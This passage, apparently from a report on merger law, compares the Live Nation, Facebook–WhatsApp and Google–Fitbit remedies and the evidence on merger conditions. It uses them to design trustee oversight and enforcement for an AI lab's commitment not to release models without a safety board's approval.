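Thirty-three states and the District of Columbia rejected the settlement and continued the trial. On April 15, 2026, the jury found for them on every count. It found that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolized ticketing at major concert venues, and that Live Nation had illegally monopolized large amphitheaters and forced artists who wanted to play in them to use its promotion services. It also found that fans had overpaid by an average of $1.72 per ticket. *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026) explains that the Clayton Act automatically triples such damages, to $5.16 per ticket.

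The jury did not decide whether Live Nation had broken the consent decree. The monopoly claims concerned how the company gained and kept its power over whole markets, whereas breaching the decree meant threatening or punishing a particular venue. The states could therefore rely on conduct that the decrees allowed, such as long exclusive contracts, and conduct that the retaliation ban did not cover, such as the pressure on artists. Conversely, a threat that a venue ignored would have violated the decree without affecting the market.

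The verdict is therefore stronger evidence about the remedy than about the breaches. The decree was supposed to preserve competition in ticketing, but sixteen years later a jury found that Ticketmaster had an illegal monopoly. That would be a failure even if Live Nation had followed every rule. The structural measures did not prevent the monopoly either. According to AEG, AXS has not won a ticketing contract since the merger at any NBA or NHL arena unaffiliated with AEG. Rivals could license Ticketmaster's software, but they could not offer venues Live Nation's concerts.

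Live Nation has asked Subramanian to overturn the verdict, arguing that the states proved no economic harm to venues and that emotion swayed the jury, according to Houghton (2026), in *Live Nations Demands Judge Overturn Monopoly Jury Verdict*. The jury's overcharge finding, however, concerned fans. Ticketmaster pays venues part of its fees, so some venues may benefit from a monopoly while their customers pay for it.

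### Quick relief or a breakup

The Justice Department defends its settlement mainly by arguing that it brings change sooner. The states must still win a ruling on remedies and then survive the appeals, while the settlement delivers "real reform today", according to the department, quoted in Complete Music Update's *US Department Of Justice defends its Live Nation settlement* (2026). The department also says the settlement improves competition in artist promotion and venue booking. Subramanian removed those markets from the case in February, so the states cannot easily use their verdict to get relief there.

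Acting quickly matters because Houghton expects appeals to last into 2028, and an appeals court could reverse the verdict. Modest changes now would be better than a breakup that never comes. But acting quickly helps little if the promise does not work, and the department itself alleged in 2020 that Live Nation had been violating the ban on retaliation almost from the start.

Settling has also turned out to be slow, although it was supposed to be the quick route. Under the Tunney Act, a 1974 law, a judge must find that a government antitrust settlement serves the public interest. The department argues that the judge must approve a settlement within the range of acceptability, even if he would have ordered something stronger. The department did not publish the proposed decree for public comment until July. In May, the states had already complained in a letter from the New York Attorney General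 (2026) that waiting for this review would prolong the harm the jury had found. They wanted to start gathering evidence on remedies before the review was complete.

On October 22, Live Nation disclosed contacts with the White House that it had not previously reported, including a February call between Rapino and President Trump. The states are urging Subramanian to examine those talks and to reject or change the settlement. The judge had not ruled as of November 24, when Houghton wrote that he expected decisions on Live Nation's challenges to the verdict before the end of the year and a non-jury trial on remedies as early as February 2027. The states want Live Nation to sell Ticketmaster and, according to AEG, amphitheaters as well.

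### Four administrations

President Obama's Justice Department approved the merger with conditions. President Trump's first administration documented the alleged violations and extended the decree, and President Biden's sued to break up the company. Trump's second administration settled that case a week into the trial. Enforcement hasn't followed party lines neatly, since one Trump appointee said Live Nation had broken its promises and another let it keep Ticketmaster.

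The call to Trump does not prove that politics decided the outcome, because the judge had just narrowed the case and sensible litigators settle when their position weakens. Bloomberg Government's *Live Nation’s DOJ Settlement Is Good Deal for States, Consumers* (2026), an opinion piece from early April, argued that the narrowing had made a breakup unlikely. Two weeks later the jury sided with the states on everything it had to decide, so by settling the department gave up at least a victory at trial. Whatever the department's reasons, one person at the top of the antitrust division could change the government's position without consulting the lawyers in the courtroom.

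This risk would be greater for a safety commitment. Federal officials had no reason to want Live Nation to threaten arenas, but they may want an AI company to abandon a promise, as the Pentagon did when it pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use. If a federal agency were the only enforcer, the government could release the buyer from the commitment in return for something it wanted more.

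The states kept the Live Nation case going because US antitrust law lets them sue in their own right. Early signs of their independence came in January 2020, when seven states declined to tell the department whether they would oppose the amended decree. That decree also let any plaintiff, including a state, go to court over a breach. But the department could reject the monitor's recommendations after consulting the states.

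No comparable law lets every state enforce a promise about releasing AI models. To enforce one, a state would need to be a party to the settlement, with its own right to sue and to receive the monitor's reports. It should also have to consent before anyone weakens the terms. The buyer would lose some certainty, because settling with one enforcer would no longer end the dispute. Live Nation has this problem now. One judge is considering both a federal settlement that lets it keep Ticketmaster and a request from the states to make it give up Ticketmaster.

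### Pressure on evaluators and board members

The specimen clause, which bans releasing a model without a safety board's approval, would in one respect be easier to police than the ban on retaliation, because customers notice when a company launches a model. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice pressure on the people whose judgment the clause depends on. An outside evaluator who needs the lab's permission to test its models is in much the same position as an arena that needs Live Nation's concerts. If the lab stops inviting a critical evaluator, it can cite cost or security, and the explanation may be true.

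Anonymity would protect complainants less than it did in 2020. The Justice Department could describe Venue D without naming it because the country has many arenas. If only three organizations had tested a model before release, the lab would quickly work out which one had complained.

The clause should therefore not require anyone to prove the lab's purpose. If the lab cut off an evaluator or removed a board member within a year of an unfavorable report, it would have to prove that it would have done so anyway. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 has a similar rule for whistleblowers. Employees of public companies who report fraud need only show that the report contributed to their dismissal, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

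Buyers could reasonably object that this protects incompetent evaluators along with brave ones. A fixed term would reduce that problem. If the contract guaranteed an evaluator three years of access and payment, the lab could choose someone else at the end, but until then it could not use continued access to influence the evaluator's reports.

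## Facebook, WhatsApp, Google and Fitbit: promises about data and the trustees who check them

Live Nation's decree had no outside monitor for its first ten years. The European Commission often requires one from the start. Two technology deals show what a monitor can add. When Facebook bought the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, the Commission relied on Facebook's own account of what its technology could do. When it approved Google's purchase of the fitness-tracker maker Fitbit in 2020, it obtained detailed promises and had a monitoring trustee check them.

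### What Facebook told the Commission

In 2014 the Commission wanted to know whether Facebook could combine the users of the two services, which would require matching Facebook accounts to WhatsApp phone numbers. Outsiders suggested that this would be relatively easy, according to Mondaq's *Commission fines Facebook 110 million for providing misleading information in WhatsApp review*. Facebook said in its notification of the deal that it could not match accounts automatically and reliably, and repeated this in September when the Commission asked specifically. The Commission recorded the claim in its decision, which Bird & Bird's *Automatic linking of Facebook and WhatsApp accounts* quotes, and approved the purchase without conditions on October 3.

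In August 2016 WhatsApp changed its terms so that it could link users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities unless they opted out. Facebook had warned the European Commission on June 30, in a paper about planned improvements that relied on a form of matching "not widely available in 2014", according to the Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer*. The Commission investigated and found that the matching had already been possible in 2014 and that Facebook's staff had known this. In March 2017 Facebook admitted that it had negligently given incorrect or misleading information.

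Two months later the Commission fined Facebook €110 million, about 0.7 percent of the €15 billion purchase price reported in *EU clears Facebook's $19 bn buyout of WhatsApp* (2014). The legal maximum, 1 percent of annual turnover, would have been about twice as much, according to Agence Europe's *Facebook fined EUR110 million for providing incorrect information when it acquired WhatsApp*, but the Commission gave Facebook credit for cooperating. The fine was still far above the €50,000 cap that applied before 2004, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *European Commission fines Facebook 110 million for providing misleading information* (2017).

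The Commission fined Facebook for giving two misleading answers. Facebook had never promised to keep the accounts apart, so if its statement had been true in 2014, it could have started building the matching system the day after the deal closed without breaching EU merger law. The European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) explains that the approval still stood because officials had also assessed the deal assuming that matching was possible, and had found no harm to competition.

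When a buyer tells a regulator that it cannot do something, it is only describing its current technology. A lab might truthfully state that none of its models can help design a pathogen, then a year later train one that can. Protection against that requires the buyer to promise that it will not train such a model.

### What Google promised about Fitbit

Fitbit's devices record heart rates, sleep and exercise. The European Commission feared that this data would strengthen Google's already powerful position in online advertising, and it rejected Google's first two offers as inadequate. The first would have lasted only five years, and it defined Google's advertising business so narrowly that Google would have had ample room to get around the commitment. The Commission's *Case M.9660* (2020) contains the final offer, in which Google made three promises.

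Google's first promise is to keep European users' health and fitness data out of its advertising. The definition of advertising lists Google's existing products and covers future ones. Google must hold the data in a separate store, log every person and service with access, and record that none of those people report to the advertising business. It must also let users choose whether other Google services, such as Search and Maps, may use the data.

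The other two promises protect competitors' access. Health and fitness apps from other companies can keep using Fitbit data free of charge if the user consents. The list of available data grows whenever at least three of the five largest rival device makers offer a new type for free. Competing watches can also keep connecting to Android phones on the same terms as Google's own devices. Google may not undermine this access indirectly, for example by showing warning messages or attaching conditions to its app store.

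All three promises run until December 2030. The Commission can then extend only the advertising promise, by up to ten years, if it can justify doing so. Linklaters' *Google closes its acquisition of Fitbit following European Commission conditional clearance* called a possible twenty-year term unprecedented, since behavioral commitments had traditionally lasted five years. A similar option to extend would suit AI safety commitments, because nobody knows at the time of the sale how long the danger will last.

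Under one exception, which is broader than it looks, Google may take steps to protect the "rights, property, or safety" of itself, its users or the public. If a contract about releasing AI models had the same wording, a buyer could cite it to launch a model without approval, arguing that its customers urgently needed the model to defend themselves against hackers.

The access promises come with their own dispute procedure. An app developer or device maker complains in writing to Google and the trustee, and the two sides have up to fifteen working days to settle. The trustee proposes a solution within eight working days. If the talks fail, the complainant can go to arbitration in London. If it presents a plausible case, it wins unless Google produces evidence to the contrary. The arbitrators can issue a preliminary ruling within a month of their confirmation, and that ruling takes effect immediately.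 They should normally finish the case within six months. By comparison, the Ben & Jerry's directors waited 21 months for a ruling on who was allowed to sue.

This procedure doesn't cover the advertising promise. A Fitbit owner who suspects that Google is using heart rate data to choose advertisements can write to the trustee but has no right to arbitration. The owner would also struggle to present even a plausible case, because people don't know why they are seeing a particular advertisement, whereas app developers know at once when they lose access to data.

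There appears to be no public evidence on whether Google has kept its promises. The trustee should have filed about eleven half-yearly reports by now, but the commitments do not require anyone to publish them. The Commission does not seem to have accused Google of a breach, which could mean either that Google has complied or that a breach has gone undetected.

### How a monitoring trustee works

Google's commitments set out the whole procedure, much of which is standard in European merger cases.

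1. Within four weeks of the approval, Google proposes one or more candidates who are independent of both companies. It also submits a draft mandate and an outline of how the trustee would work.
2. The Commission accepts or rejects the candidates and can rewrite the mandate. If it turns everyone down, Google has a week to offer at least two more names. If the Commission rejects those as well, it chooses the trustee itself.
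3. The trustee takes up its duties by the time the deal closes. It audits a fixed list of points twice a year, examines how Google produces its access logs, answers questions from outsiders and suggests corrections to Google. The Commission can give it instructions.
4. Google must allow "full and complete access" to the records, staff, sites and technical information that the trustee reasonably needs. It may withhold copies of legally privileged documents.
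5. The trustee hires a technical expert at Google's expense. Google can object to the choice, but the Commission can overrule it, and only the trustee may instruct the expert.
6. The trustee reports to the Commission within fifteen working days of the end of each half-year, and promptly if it has reasonable grounds to conclude that Google has broken a promise. Google receives a copy without the confidential parts.
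7. Google pays the trustee, and protects it against most legal claims arising from its work.
8. Google can replace the trustee only for good cause and with the Commission's prior approval. Otherwise the trustee stays until the Commission discharges it.

The nomination rule is more generous to the company than Live Nation's decree, under which the Justice Department picks the monitor.

### Where the checking fails

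A trustee depends on the company it monitors. Google suggests the first candidates and pays the one appointed. A firm that does this work regularly also wants other merging companies to nominate it, and few of them will look for a trustee known for being difficult. The Commission's veto gives trustees a reason to be strict, because one that misses an embarrassing breach may not be appointed again. But the Commission can hold a missed breach against the trustee only if it learns of the breach some other way.

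The trustee also depends on Google for its evidence, since it mostly reads logs that Google's systems produce. The European Commission partly addressed this in the final version by letting the trustee examine how Google generates the logs. The Commission expected this to make it much harder to hide violations in technical features.

Confidentiality keeps outsiders from helping the trustee check Google's promises. The trustee can share confidential material only with the Commission, its technical expert and Ireland's data protection regulator. Google has good reason to want this, because a full report would describe how it secures sensitive data. But security researchers and rival companies, who might notice something the trustee had overlooked, never learn what it looked at.

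A further weakness is that the trustee may lack technical expertise. According to the European Commission's *Monitoring Trustee in Case M.9660*, the Commission approved the London branch of ING, a Dutch bank, as monitoring trustee in January 2021. The Commission had earlier complained that Google's first offer referred only to "a technical expert". The final text requires experience in cybersecurity, data governance, algorithms and privacy, among other fields, but a trustee can meet the requirement by hiring an expert. A bank is probably good at running an audit on schedule, but it still needs the expert to tell it which questions to ask.

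An audit of the records can't detect some breaches. ING has to check that everyone in the access log also appears in the approval records, and that each approval gives a reason unrelated to advertising. Neither check would catch an engineer who gave a false reason.

Respondents to the Commission's consultations twice raised a subtler problem, which they called algorithm contamination. Suppose Google Search, with a user's consent, learns from exercise records which pages that user will like. If an advertising system then learns from Search's rankings, it benefits from the health data without accessing the data store. The Commission accepted that this could happen, but judged the effect extremely limited and a specific ban disproportionate. It relied on data from Google, which had argued that prevention would be very burdensome and prone to error. The public version of the decision leaves out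 Google's estimate of the effect, so outsiders cannot check it.

### Large penalties, rarely used

The EU's penalties for breaking a merger commitment are much heavier than the one Facebook paid. In the Fitbit case, the Commission made Google's three promises conditions of the approval and classed the rules on the trustee and arbitration as obligations. The approval no longer applies if Google breaks a condition, and the Commission may revoke it if Google breaks an obligation, for example by obstructing the trustee.

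The Commission can also fine a company up to 10 percent of its annual worldwide turnover. To make a company carry out an obligation, it can also impose periodic payments, which the EU Merger Regulation caps at 5 percent of average daily turnover for each working day.

Based on Alphabet's 2024 revenue, the largest possible fine would be about $35 billion, roughly 17 times the $2.1 billion Google paid for Fitbit. A fine that large can satisfy the deterrence condition, *p* × *S* > *G*, even when the chance of proof is very low. A breach worth $1 billion to Google would not be profitable if Google thought there was even a 3 percent chance of the full fine.

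Google has little reason to see such a chance, because the Commission has rarely used these powers. It first formally accused a company of breaking merger commitments in February 2019, Tech Monitor reported. The company, Telefónica, had won approval to buy the German mobile network E-Plus in 2014 after promising to strengthen smaller rivals. Telefónica risked a fine of up to 10 percent of global revenue or the loss of the approval, according to Bloomberg Law's *Telefonica Risks Fine or E-Plus Deal Unraveling in EU Probe* (2019). Boyce's *Telefónica avoids EU sanction over E-Plus merger commitments* (2021) reported that the Commission closed the case two years later without a fine and gave no details. The Commission does not appear to have fined any company for breaking a merger commitment since.

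The Commission has been much more willing to punish false information. It fined General Electric €52 million in 2019, according to WilmerHale's *A Review of 2019 EU Merger Control* (2020). Reed Smith (2021) describes a €7.5 million fine over a merger approved six years earlier. In October 2026 the Commission fined the building materials company Kingspan €40 million for misleading answers in a 2021 review, according to The Brussels Times' *EU slaps €40m penalty for false claims in construction sector merger* (2026). These cases are probably easier to prove because the Commission already has the false statement in its files and needs only internal documents that contradict it. Proving a broken promise requires evidence of what the company did years later.

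The Commission has punished a broken promise when the breach was easy to see. In 2013 it fined Microsoft about $732 million for breaking an antitrust settlement, according to PYMNTS's *EU unprecedented fine hits Microsoft*. Microsoft had agreed in 2009 to offer consumers a choice of internet browsers, and anyone setting up a computer could see whether the choice appeared.

The threat to revoke an approval becomes less credible every year. The Commission expected Google to move Fitbit users to Google accounts, and the more users it moves, the less there is to separate. An AI lab would be even harder to restore. Once a buyer has merged the lab's researchers with its own and trained new models with both teams, as Google did with DeepMind, a regulator can't restore the company that existed before the sale.

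### A trustee for the specimen clause

Google's commitments are a useful model for checking the specimen clause and its ban on unapproved releases. The trustee's powers might read:

> The trustee may inspect the records of every training run, the results and settings of every evaluation, and a current list of the people and systems that can use each model. It may interview any employee in private. The buyer must notify the trustee at least 14 days before any release.

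The training records show which models exist. If the lab supplies the list of models, the trustee cannot tell whether one is missing, so it should compare the list with the lab's computing bills. A large training run is hard to hide. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. Further training can make an existing model more capable for far less money, so the trustee also needs a record of every later change.

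The evaluation results show whether a model has crossed the threshold. A lab could make a model appear to be below the threshold by testing it badly, for instance by giving it too little time or no tools, or by abandoning a test that seemed likely to show a crossing. The trustee therefore needs the raw results, including those of unfinished tests, and its expert should repeat a sample of the tests on the version the lab intends to release.

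The list of users is the best check on internal deployments. Google must keep a similar record of every service that can access the Fitbit data and where each one stores it. For an AI lab, such a record would reveal a "pilot" with 500 outside customers, or a sister company quietly using an unapproved model. It would also show whether the lab's own engineers were using the model, which matters if the contract counts internal use as release.

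The map should include other models, because AI labs have their own version of algorithm contamination. In distillation, a lab trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model might stay below the threshold and still learn much of what the unapproved model can do. The Commission could reasonably treat a leak between algorithms as trivial when it concerned fitness data and advertisements, but under the specimen clause such a leak could be the easiest way to avoid needing the board's approval.

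Interviews can reveal what the records omit, such as an executive pressuring a tester, or a board presentation that left out things the engineers knew. Google must give its trustee access to staff, but the commitments do not bar managers and company lawyers from sitting in on the interviews. A lab's trustee should be able to interview people alone, and the contract should release current and former employees from any confidentiality duty that would stop them from speaking to the trustee.

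Buyers would object that this exposes their most valuable secrets to an outsider. The concern is fair because a leak of a model's weights could do more harm than an early release. To limit the risk, the expert could work on the lab's premises and machines and take no copies away.

Even with these powers, the trustee could not stop a launch, just as ING can only recommend and report. Advance notice has a precedent in the Fitbit case, where Google must normally tell the trustee ten days before changing the terms on which app developers get data. A lab's trustee should also be able to invoke the hold pending arbitration that a safety board would need.

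Somebody also has to act on the trustee's reports. ING reports to a regulator that could fine Google billions. If founders and a buyer appointed a trustee under a private contract, nobody with any power would receive its reports unless the contract named a recipient with standing to sue, such as the members of the safety board.

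## How often merger remedies work, and how regulators changed course

Live Nation's decree and Google's Fitbit promises are two of the hundreds of sets of conditions that competition authorities have attached to mergers. Economists and the authorities themselves have studied how such conditions turned out. None of these studies looked at safety, but their results are the best evidence available on how often an authority can make a company act against its own interest after a merger.

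### What the studies found

*Merger Remedies Study* (2005), by Kopke, Kraak and colleagues at the European Commission, examined conditions that the Commission had accepted in the late 1990s. It relied heavily on interviews with people who had helped carry out those conditions. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied later American orders in a similar way, and the FTC (2017) announced that its remedies had worked in "the vast majority of cases". Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has published case studies since 2007, and its *Merger remedy evaluations* (2023) brings them together.

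The economist John Kwoka, who co-wrote the 2011 white paper on behavioral remedies, looked at prices instead. His *Merger Remedies* (2016) collected published studies of what customers paid after particular mergers and sorted them by the type of remedy the authority had used.

The European Commission also paid for a study of its antitrust remedies, which it published in 2025. *Fixing the fix* (Ritz, Wünschmann and von Schreitter, 2025) summarizes the study, which covers conduct cases, such as those against companies for abusing a dominant position, but not mergers.

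| Study | Sample | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kopke and colleagues | 96 remedies in 40 EU merger decisions, 1996–2000 | The remedy met its competition aim within three to five years | Of 85 rated, 57% effective, 24% partly effective, 7% ineffective, 12% unclear |
| FTC | 89 US merger orders, 2006–2012, with 50 studied in depth | Competition returned to its earlier level | More than 80% of the 50 succeeded |
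| Kwoka | About 50 studies with 120 price observations | No net rise in price | Prices rose 7.1% after divestitures and 16.0% after behavioral remedies |
| CMA | 23 UK merger cases | The remedy dealt with the problem and worked as expected | Lessons from each case, with no overall rate |
| Ritz and colleagues, on the 2025 study | 108 EU conduct decisions, 2003–2022, with 12 studied in depth | The remedy had its intended effect on the market | Fewer than half fully effective; two thirds of purely behavioral remedies partly or wholly ineffective |

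Structural remedies did better than behavioral ones in every comparison. In the 2025 study, companies always carried out structural remedies, which were generally effective. Kopke and colleagues found that 36 of 64 divestitures worked fully, as did 10 of 13 remedies that made a company leave a joint venture. Of the five rated remedies that gave competitors access to assets such as a network or a patent, two worked.

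The evidence against behavioral remedies is weaker than these percentages suggest. If the five access remedies were a random sample, two successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 5 and 85 percent. Kwoka's figure of 16 percent comes from four mergers. Ritz and colleagues do not say how many remedies "two thirds" is based on, but if it comes from the twelve cases studied in depth, it covers only a handful of remedies.

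The 2025 study is still useful for understanding how behavioral remedies fail. In one case, a company that had to give rival developers technical information supplied incomplete, unusable documents, and it took years of litigation to get better ones. In another, the company formally complied, but the researchers could not tell whether the remedy had any effect because there was no monitoring trustee and the main companies in the market would not talk to them. The researchers recommended making monitoring trustees standard.

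### Why the results conflict

The studies reach different conclusions partly because they use different definitions of success. Kopke and colleagues found that results varied widely by measure even within a single set of divestitures. Three to five years after the sale, 94 percent of the divested businesses were still operating, and 88 percent of the buyers who answered the question would have bought the business again. But a business can survive, and satisfy an owner who bought it cheaply, without putting much pressure on the merged company. Where the researchers had figures on market share, 48 percent of the businesses had lost share or disappeared, and only 18 percent had gained any.

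Success also depended on what the merging companies had to sell. In the 50 cases the FTC studied in detail, every divestiture of an ongoing business succeeded, while divestitures of narrower packages of assets succeeded about 70 percent of the time.

The results also depend on which cases each study included. The CMA included more behavioral and unusual remedies than a random sample would, because it already understood the simple ones. Kwoka could use only mergers that economists had chosen to study. Kopke and colleagues left 11 remedies out of their ratings because market changes had made them unnecessary. Five of the 11 were access remedies, half the access remedies in the sample, and most of the 11 concerned fast-moving technology such as online sales. A carefully negotiated condition on an AI lab may likewise address the wrong issue within a few years.

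Authorities tend to use behavioral remedies when there is nothing convenient to sell, as in a merger between airlines whose routes depend on each other, so some of the gap between Kwoka's 7.1 and 16.0 percent may also reflect harder mergers rather than worse remedies. The same problem affects his finding that prices rose about as much after divestitures as after mergers in general, because authorities demand divestitures in mergers that worry them. Without the remedy, prices might have risen much more.

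Vita (2018), in *Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, criticized Kwoka's statistics. Kwoka's sample had six mergers with divestitures and four with behavioral remedies, and he later conceded that three cases did not belong in it. Dropping one of them cut the average price rise after divestitures from 7.0 to 5.6 percent. Kwoka also calculated no standard errors, so nobody can tell whether his averages differ from zero by more than chance. Vita worked at the FTC, whose record Kwoka was criticizing, but he wrote in a personal capacity and his objection is sound.

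Some price evidence favors remedies. Kwoka also reports a University of East Anglia study of 27 European mergers, which found that prices rose 5.1 percent after mergers that authorities cleared outright but only 0.6 percent after those with remedies.

Interviews are also biased, because the people who know most about a remedy are the companies that bought the assets and the officials who designed the deal, and both have reasons to remember it favorably. The CMA tried to reduce this bias by hiring two outside firms for its latest five case studies. This made the studies more independent of the CMA, but both firms earn income from merger cases, one by representing merging companies before the CMA and the other by working as a monitoring trustee.

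Structural remedies seem to work more often than behavioral ones, though both seem to work less often than authorities hope. The exact success rates are not very reliable.

### Divestitures fail too

American supermarkets provide the best evidence on failed divestitures, because store closures are easy to observe. Dong, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Antitrust on Aisle Five*, used census data to follow stores that chains sold to satisfy the authorities. Employment at these stores fell by an average of 31 percent over five years, because many closed and the rest employed fewer people. Shimamoto (2026), in *Store Exit After Structural Merger Remedies in the U.S. Grocery Industry*, found that divested stores were 3.1 to 5.5 percentage points more likely than comparable stores to close within a year. The normal closure rate is 8 to 10 percent.

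Dong and colleagues found that the stores were weaker than average to begin with and often went to less capable buyers. This is unsurprising because the merging company usually proposes what to sell and to whom, and it gains nothing by selling its best stores to a strong competitor.

*Fixing the Fix* (Moss, 2024) lists the remedy for the merger of Safeway and Albertsons among several large failures. The two supermarket chains sold 146 stores to Haggen, a regional chain that had 18. Haggen filed for bankruptcy in 2015, within a year of the agreement, and Albertsons bought some of the stores back. Britain's CMA got a similar result after the dairy company Müller bought a rival's milk business in 2015. Its remedy relied on a company with little experience in the sector keeping its costs down in a difficult market, and that company eventually left the market.

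Undoing a completed merger is harder still. *Confronting Consummated Mergers* (Kwoka and Valletti, 2025) covers all 48 cases between 2001 and 2023 in which US authorities acted against a merger that had already closed. In a January 2026 summary, Kwoka and Valletti report that the divested assets had left the market within two to four years in 44 percent of cases. They could not tell whether competition recovered in the rest, so the success rate was at most 56 percent and probably lower. Authorities used purely structural remedies in only two cases, and were more likely to settle for behavioral rules alone when they had waited longer to act.

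By contrast, 94 percent of the divested businesses in the 2005 European study survived. The samples differ in many ways, but timing probably explains much of the gap, because the European authority arranged the sales as a condition of approval, before the companies had fully combined. Kwoka and Valletti also found that assets survived more often when the authority acted quickly and sold them to an established independent company. If a safety commitment relies on separating an AI lab from its buyer, the parties should settle the separation before the deal closes.

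### The turn to structural remedies

The US Justice Department used remedies more often in the years before 2016. According to Kwoka, the share of investigated mergers that it resolved with a remedy rose from 35 to 60 percent in ten years. In its 2011 policy guide, the department supported wider use of behavioral rules like those it had just accepted from Ticketmaster and the cable company Comcast.

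Makan Delrahim reversed this policy soon after he took over the department's antitrust division in 2017. In a speech that November, he argued that antitrust was law enforcement and that behavioral remedies turned it into regulation, which officials were badly equipped to carry out. Four days later, the department sued to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner, after refusing to accept promises about AT&T's behavior. The department withdrew the 2011 guide in 2018.

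The department's *Merger Remedies Manual* of September 2020 set out when the department would still accept behavioral rules on their own. The companies had to show that the merger would bring significant efficiencies they could not achieve otherwise, that no structural remedy was possible, that the rules would completely cure the harm, and that the department could enforce them. Few remedies could meet all four conditions. Delrahim himself had extended Live Nation's behavioral decree eight months earlier, although that merger was already ten years old.

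Courts were more willing to trust promises. The department's refusal did not stop AT&T from buying Time Warner. Time Warner's television business offered to let distributors take price disputes to arbitration for seven years, and the judge who approved the merger in 2018 took the offer into account. In this tactic, which lawyers call "litigating the fix", a buyer makes a promise the regulator has rejected and asks the judge to assess the merger as if the promise will be kept.

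The most thorough argument about such a promise was over Illumina's purchase of Grail. Illumina makes the machines that most laboratories use to read DNA. Grail was developing a blood test for many kinds of cancer, and its competitors needed Illumina's machines for their own tests. When Illumina bought Grail for $7.1 billion in 2021, it offered every American customer developing such tests a twelve-year contract with guaranteed supplies, prices no worse than Grail's, regular audits and arbitration.

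On paper, this was one of the best behavioral remedies anyone had proposed. An administrative judge at the FTC accepted it in 2022, but the commissioners overruled the judge in 2023. They reasoned that Illumina would still profit from helping Grail beat its rivals, and that no contract could list every way to do that. Illumina could give a rival slower technical support, for example, or design its next machine around Grail's needs. Auditors would struggle to distinguish such favoritism from ordinary business decisions. This is essentially Grossman and Hart's argument that an owner cannot commit to intervene selectively, applied to a technology that would change several times before the contract expired.

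A federal appeals court largely agreed with the FTC about the harm but sent the case back in December 2023, because the commissioners had required Illumina to prove that its offer would remove the harm entirely. Illumina had to show only that, with the offer in place, the merger was no longer likely to reduce competition substantially. Illumina gave up anyway and spun Grail off in June 2024. The European Commission had also prohibited the deal, though the EU's highest court later ruled that the Commission had no jurisdiction to review it.

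Under President Biden, the Justice Department almost stopped settling merger cases. Jonathan Kanter, who ran its antitrust division, argued that the department should usually sue to block a harmful merger instead of negotiating a remedy. *Beyond Divestitures* (Terra, Travers and Zhu, 2026) counts one merger investigation that the department resolved with a consent decree in those four years. The FTC was somewhat less strict. In 2023 it let the drug company Amgen buy Horizon in return for a promise not to bundle their products.

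### A partial reversal

By the same count, the two US agencies settled 16 merger investigations with remedies in the first 18 months of Trump's second term. This is a real change from the Biden administration, although the comparison with Biden's single settlement exaggerates it because that figure leaves out the FTC. Both agencies now invite companies to propose remedies early. Officials still prefer structural remedies, and most of the 16 settlements relied on them. For instance, when Hewlett Packard Enterprise bought Juniper Networks, it had to sell one business and license some of Juniper's source code.

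The Omnicom order is the most relevant to safety. In 2025 the advertising group bought its rival IPG and became the world's largest buyer of advertising space. The FTC approved the merger on condition that Omnicom not coordinate with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political or ideological views. Individual clients can still tell Omnicom where not to advertise.

The FTC presented this as a competition matter, because large agencies can more easily agree on a boycott when a merger leaves fewer of them. Critics thought the administration was protecting friendly media. Both can be true. The order shows that an authority that cares enough about a subject can find a way to address it through competition law. A future FTC could argue that a merger of two AI labs makes it easier for them to agree to skip safety tests, and ban such an agreement. It would have more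 trouble justifying a safety board, because that restricts what one company does by itself.

Britain has moved further. In December 2024 the CMA allowed the mobile networks Vodafone and Three to merge, which cut British networks from four to three. It accepted investment commitments, caps on some tariffs, and preset terms for the smaller companies that rent network capacity. According to Terra and colleagues, this was the first time since 2020 that the CMA had accepted a behavioral remedy after an in-depth investigation.

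The merged company must spend about £11 billion on its network over eight years, which the CMA expected would make it compete harder. The price caps and wholesale terms last three years, to protect customers until the investment takes effect. The CMA can also rely on Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, which knows the industry and would monitor the networks anyway. Britain has no equivalent regulator for AI models, so a safety condition would lack this support.

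The CMA formally adopted the new approach in its revised guidance of December 19, 2025. In *CMA publishes revised guidance on merger remedies*, Ashurst expects behavioral remedies to play a greater role. According to Osborne Clarke's *The UK CMA updates its merger remedies guidance* (2026), the CMA now judges every remedy by whether it is effective and proportionate, and no longer presumes that structural remedies are better. But it will more readily accept "enabling" remedies, which remove an obstacle to competition, than "controlling" remedies, which regulate the outcome. The specimen clause, which bans releasing a model without a safety board's approval, removes no obstacle to competition and looks much more like a controlling remedy.

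The European Union has changed least. Terra and colleagues report that the Commission cleared 20 mergers with remedies between the start of 2024 and June 2026, and that every package contained a structural solution. The European Commission (2026) published a draft of new merger guidelines on April 30 and took comments until late June. It adopted the final version on December 7, which will apply to mergers notified from January 1, 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026).

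The guidelines explain how the Commission assesses mergers and give more weight to innovation and investment. The draft did not directly address remedies, though Terra and colleagues think a more forward-looking assessment could make behavioral promises more common. The final text also explains when a member state may intervene in a merger to protect a legitimate public interest. For a government worried about an AI lab's safety, that guidance may be more useful than anything about remedies. The Commission cleared 95 percent of mergers in the past ten years without conditions, so most buyers will never have to negotiate remedies.

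### What could be structural about a safety commitment

If structural remedies work better, founders might want a structural safety commitment, but there may be nothing to sell. An authority worried about supermarket prices can order the sale of 50 stores, whereas a lab has no separate division whose sale would remove the safety risk.

A divestiture works because the new owner profits from competing, but an independent owner of an AI lab has no similar reason to be careful, and competition may push it to release models sooner. Since independence from the buyer doesn't guarantee a concern for safety, a structural safety commitment has to give power to someone who wants safety.

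Three arrangements come closest: the lab could stay under separate ownership, an outside trust could hold voting shares in it, or the lab's technology could pass to someone else if the buyer broke its promise.

### Separate ownership

The buyer could take a minority stake and a license to use the lab's models, while the founders and other investors kept control of the lab. DeepMind's founders wanted something like this when they proposed a partial spin-out from Google.

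Sellers bear most of the cost, because buyers pay extra for control and would not get it. The buyer also loses the chance to combine the two research teams, which may be its whole reason for buying.

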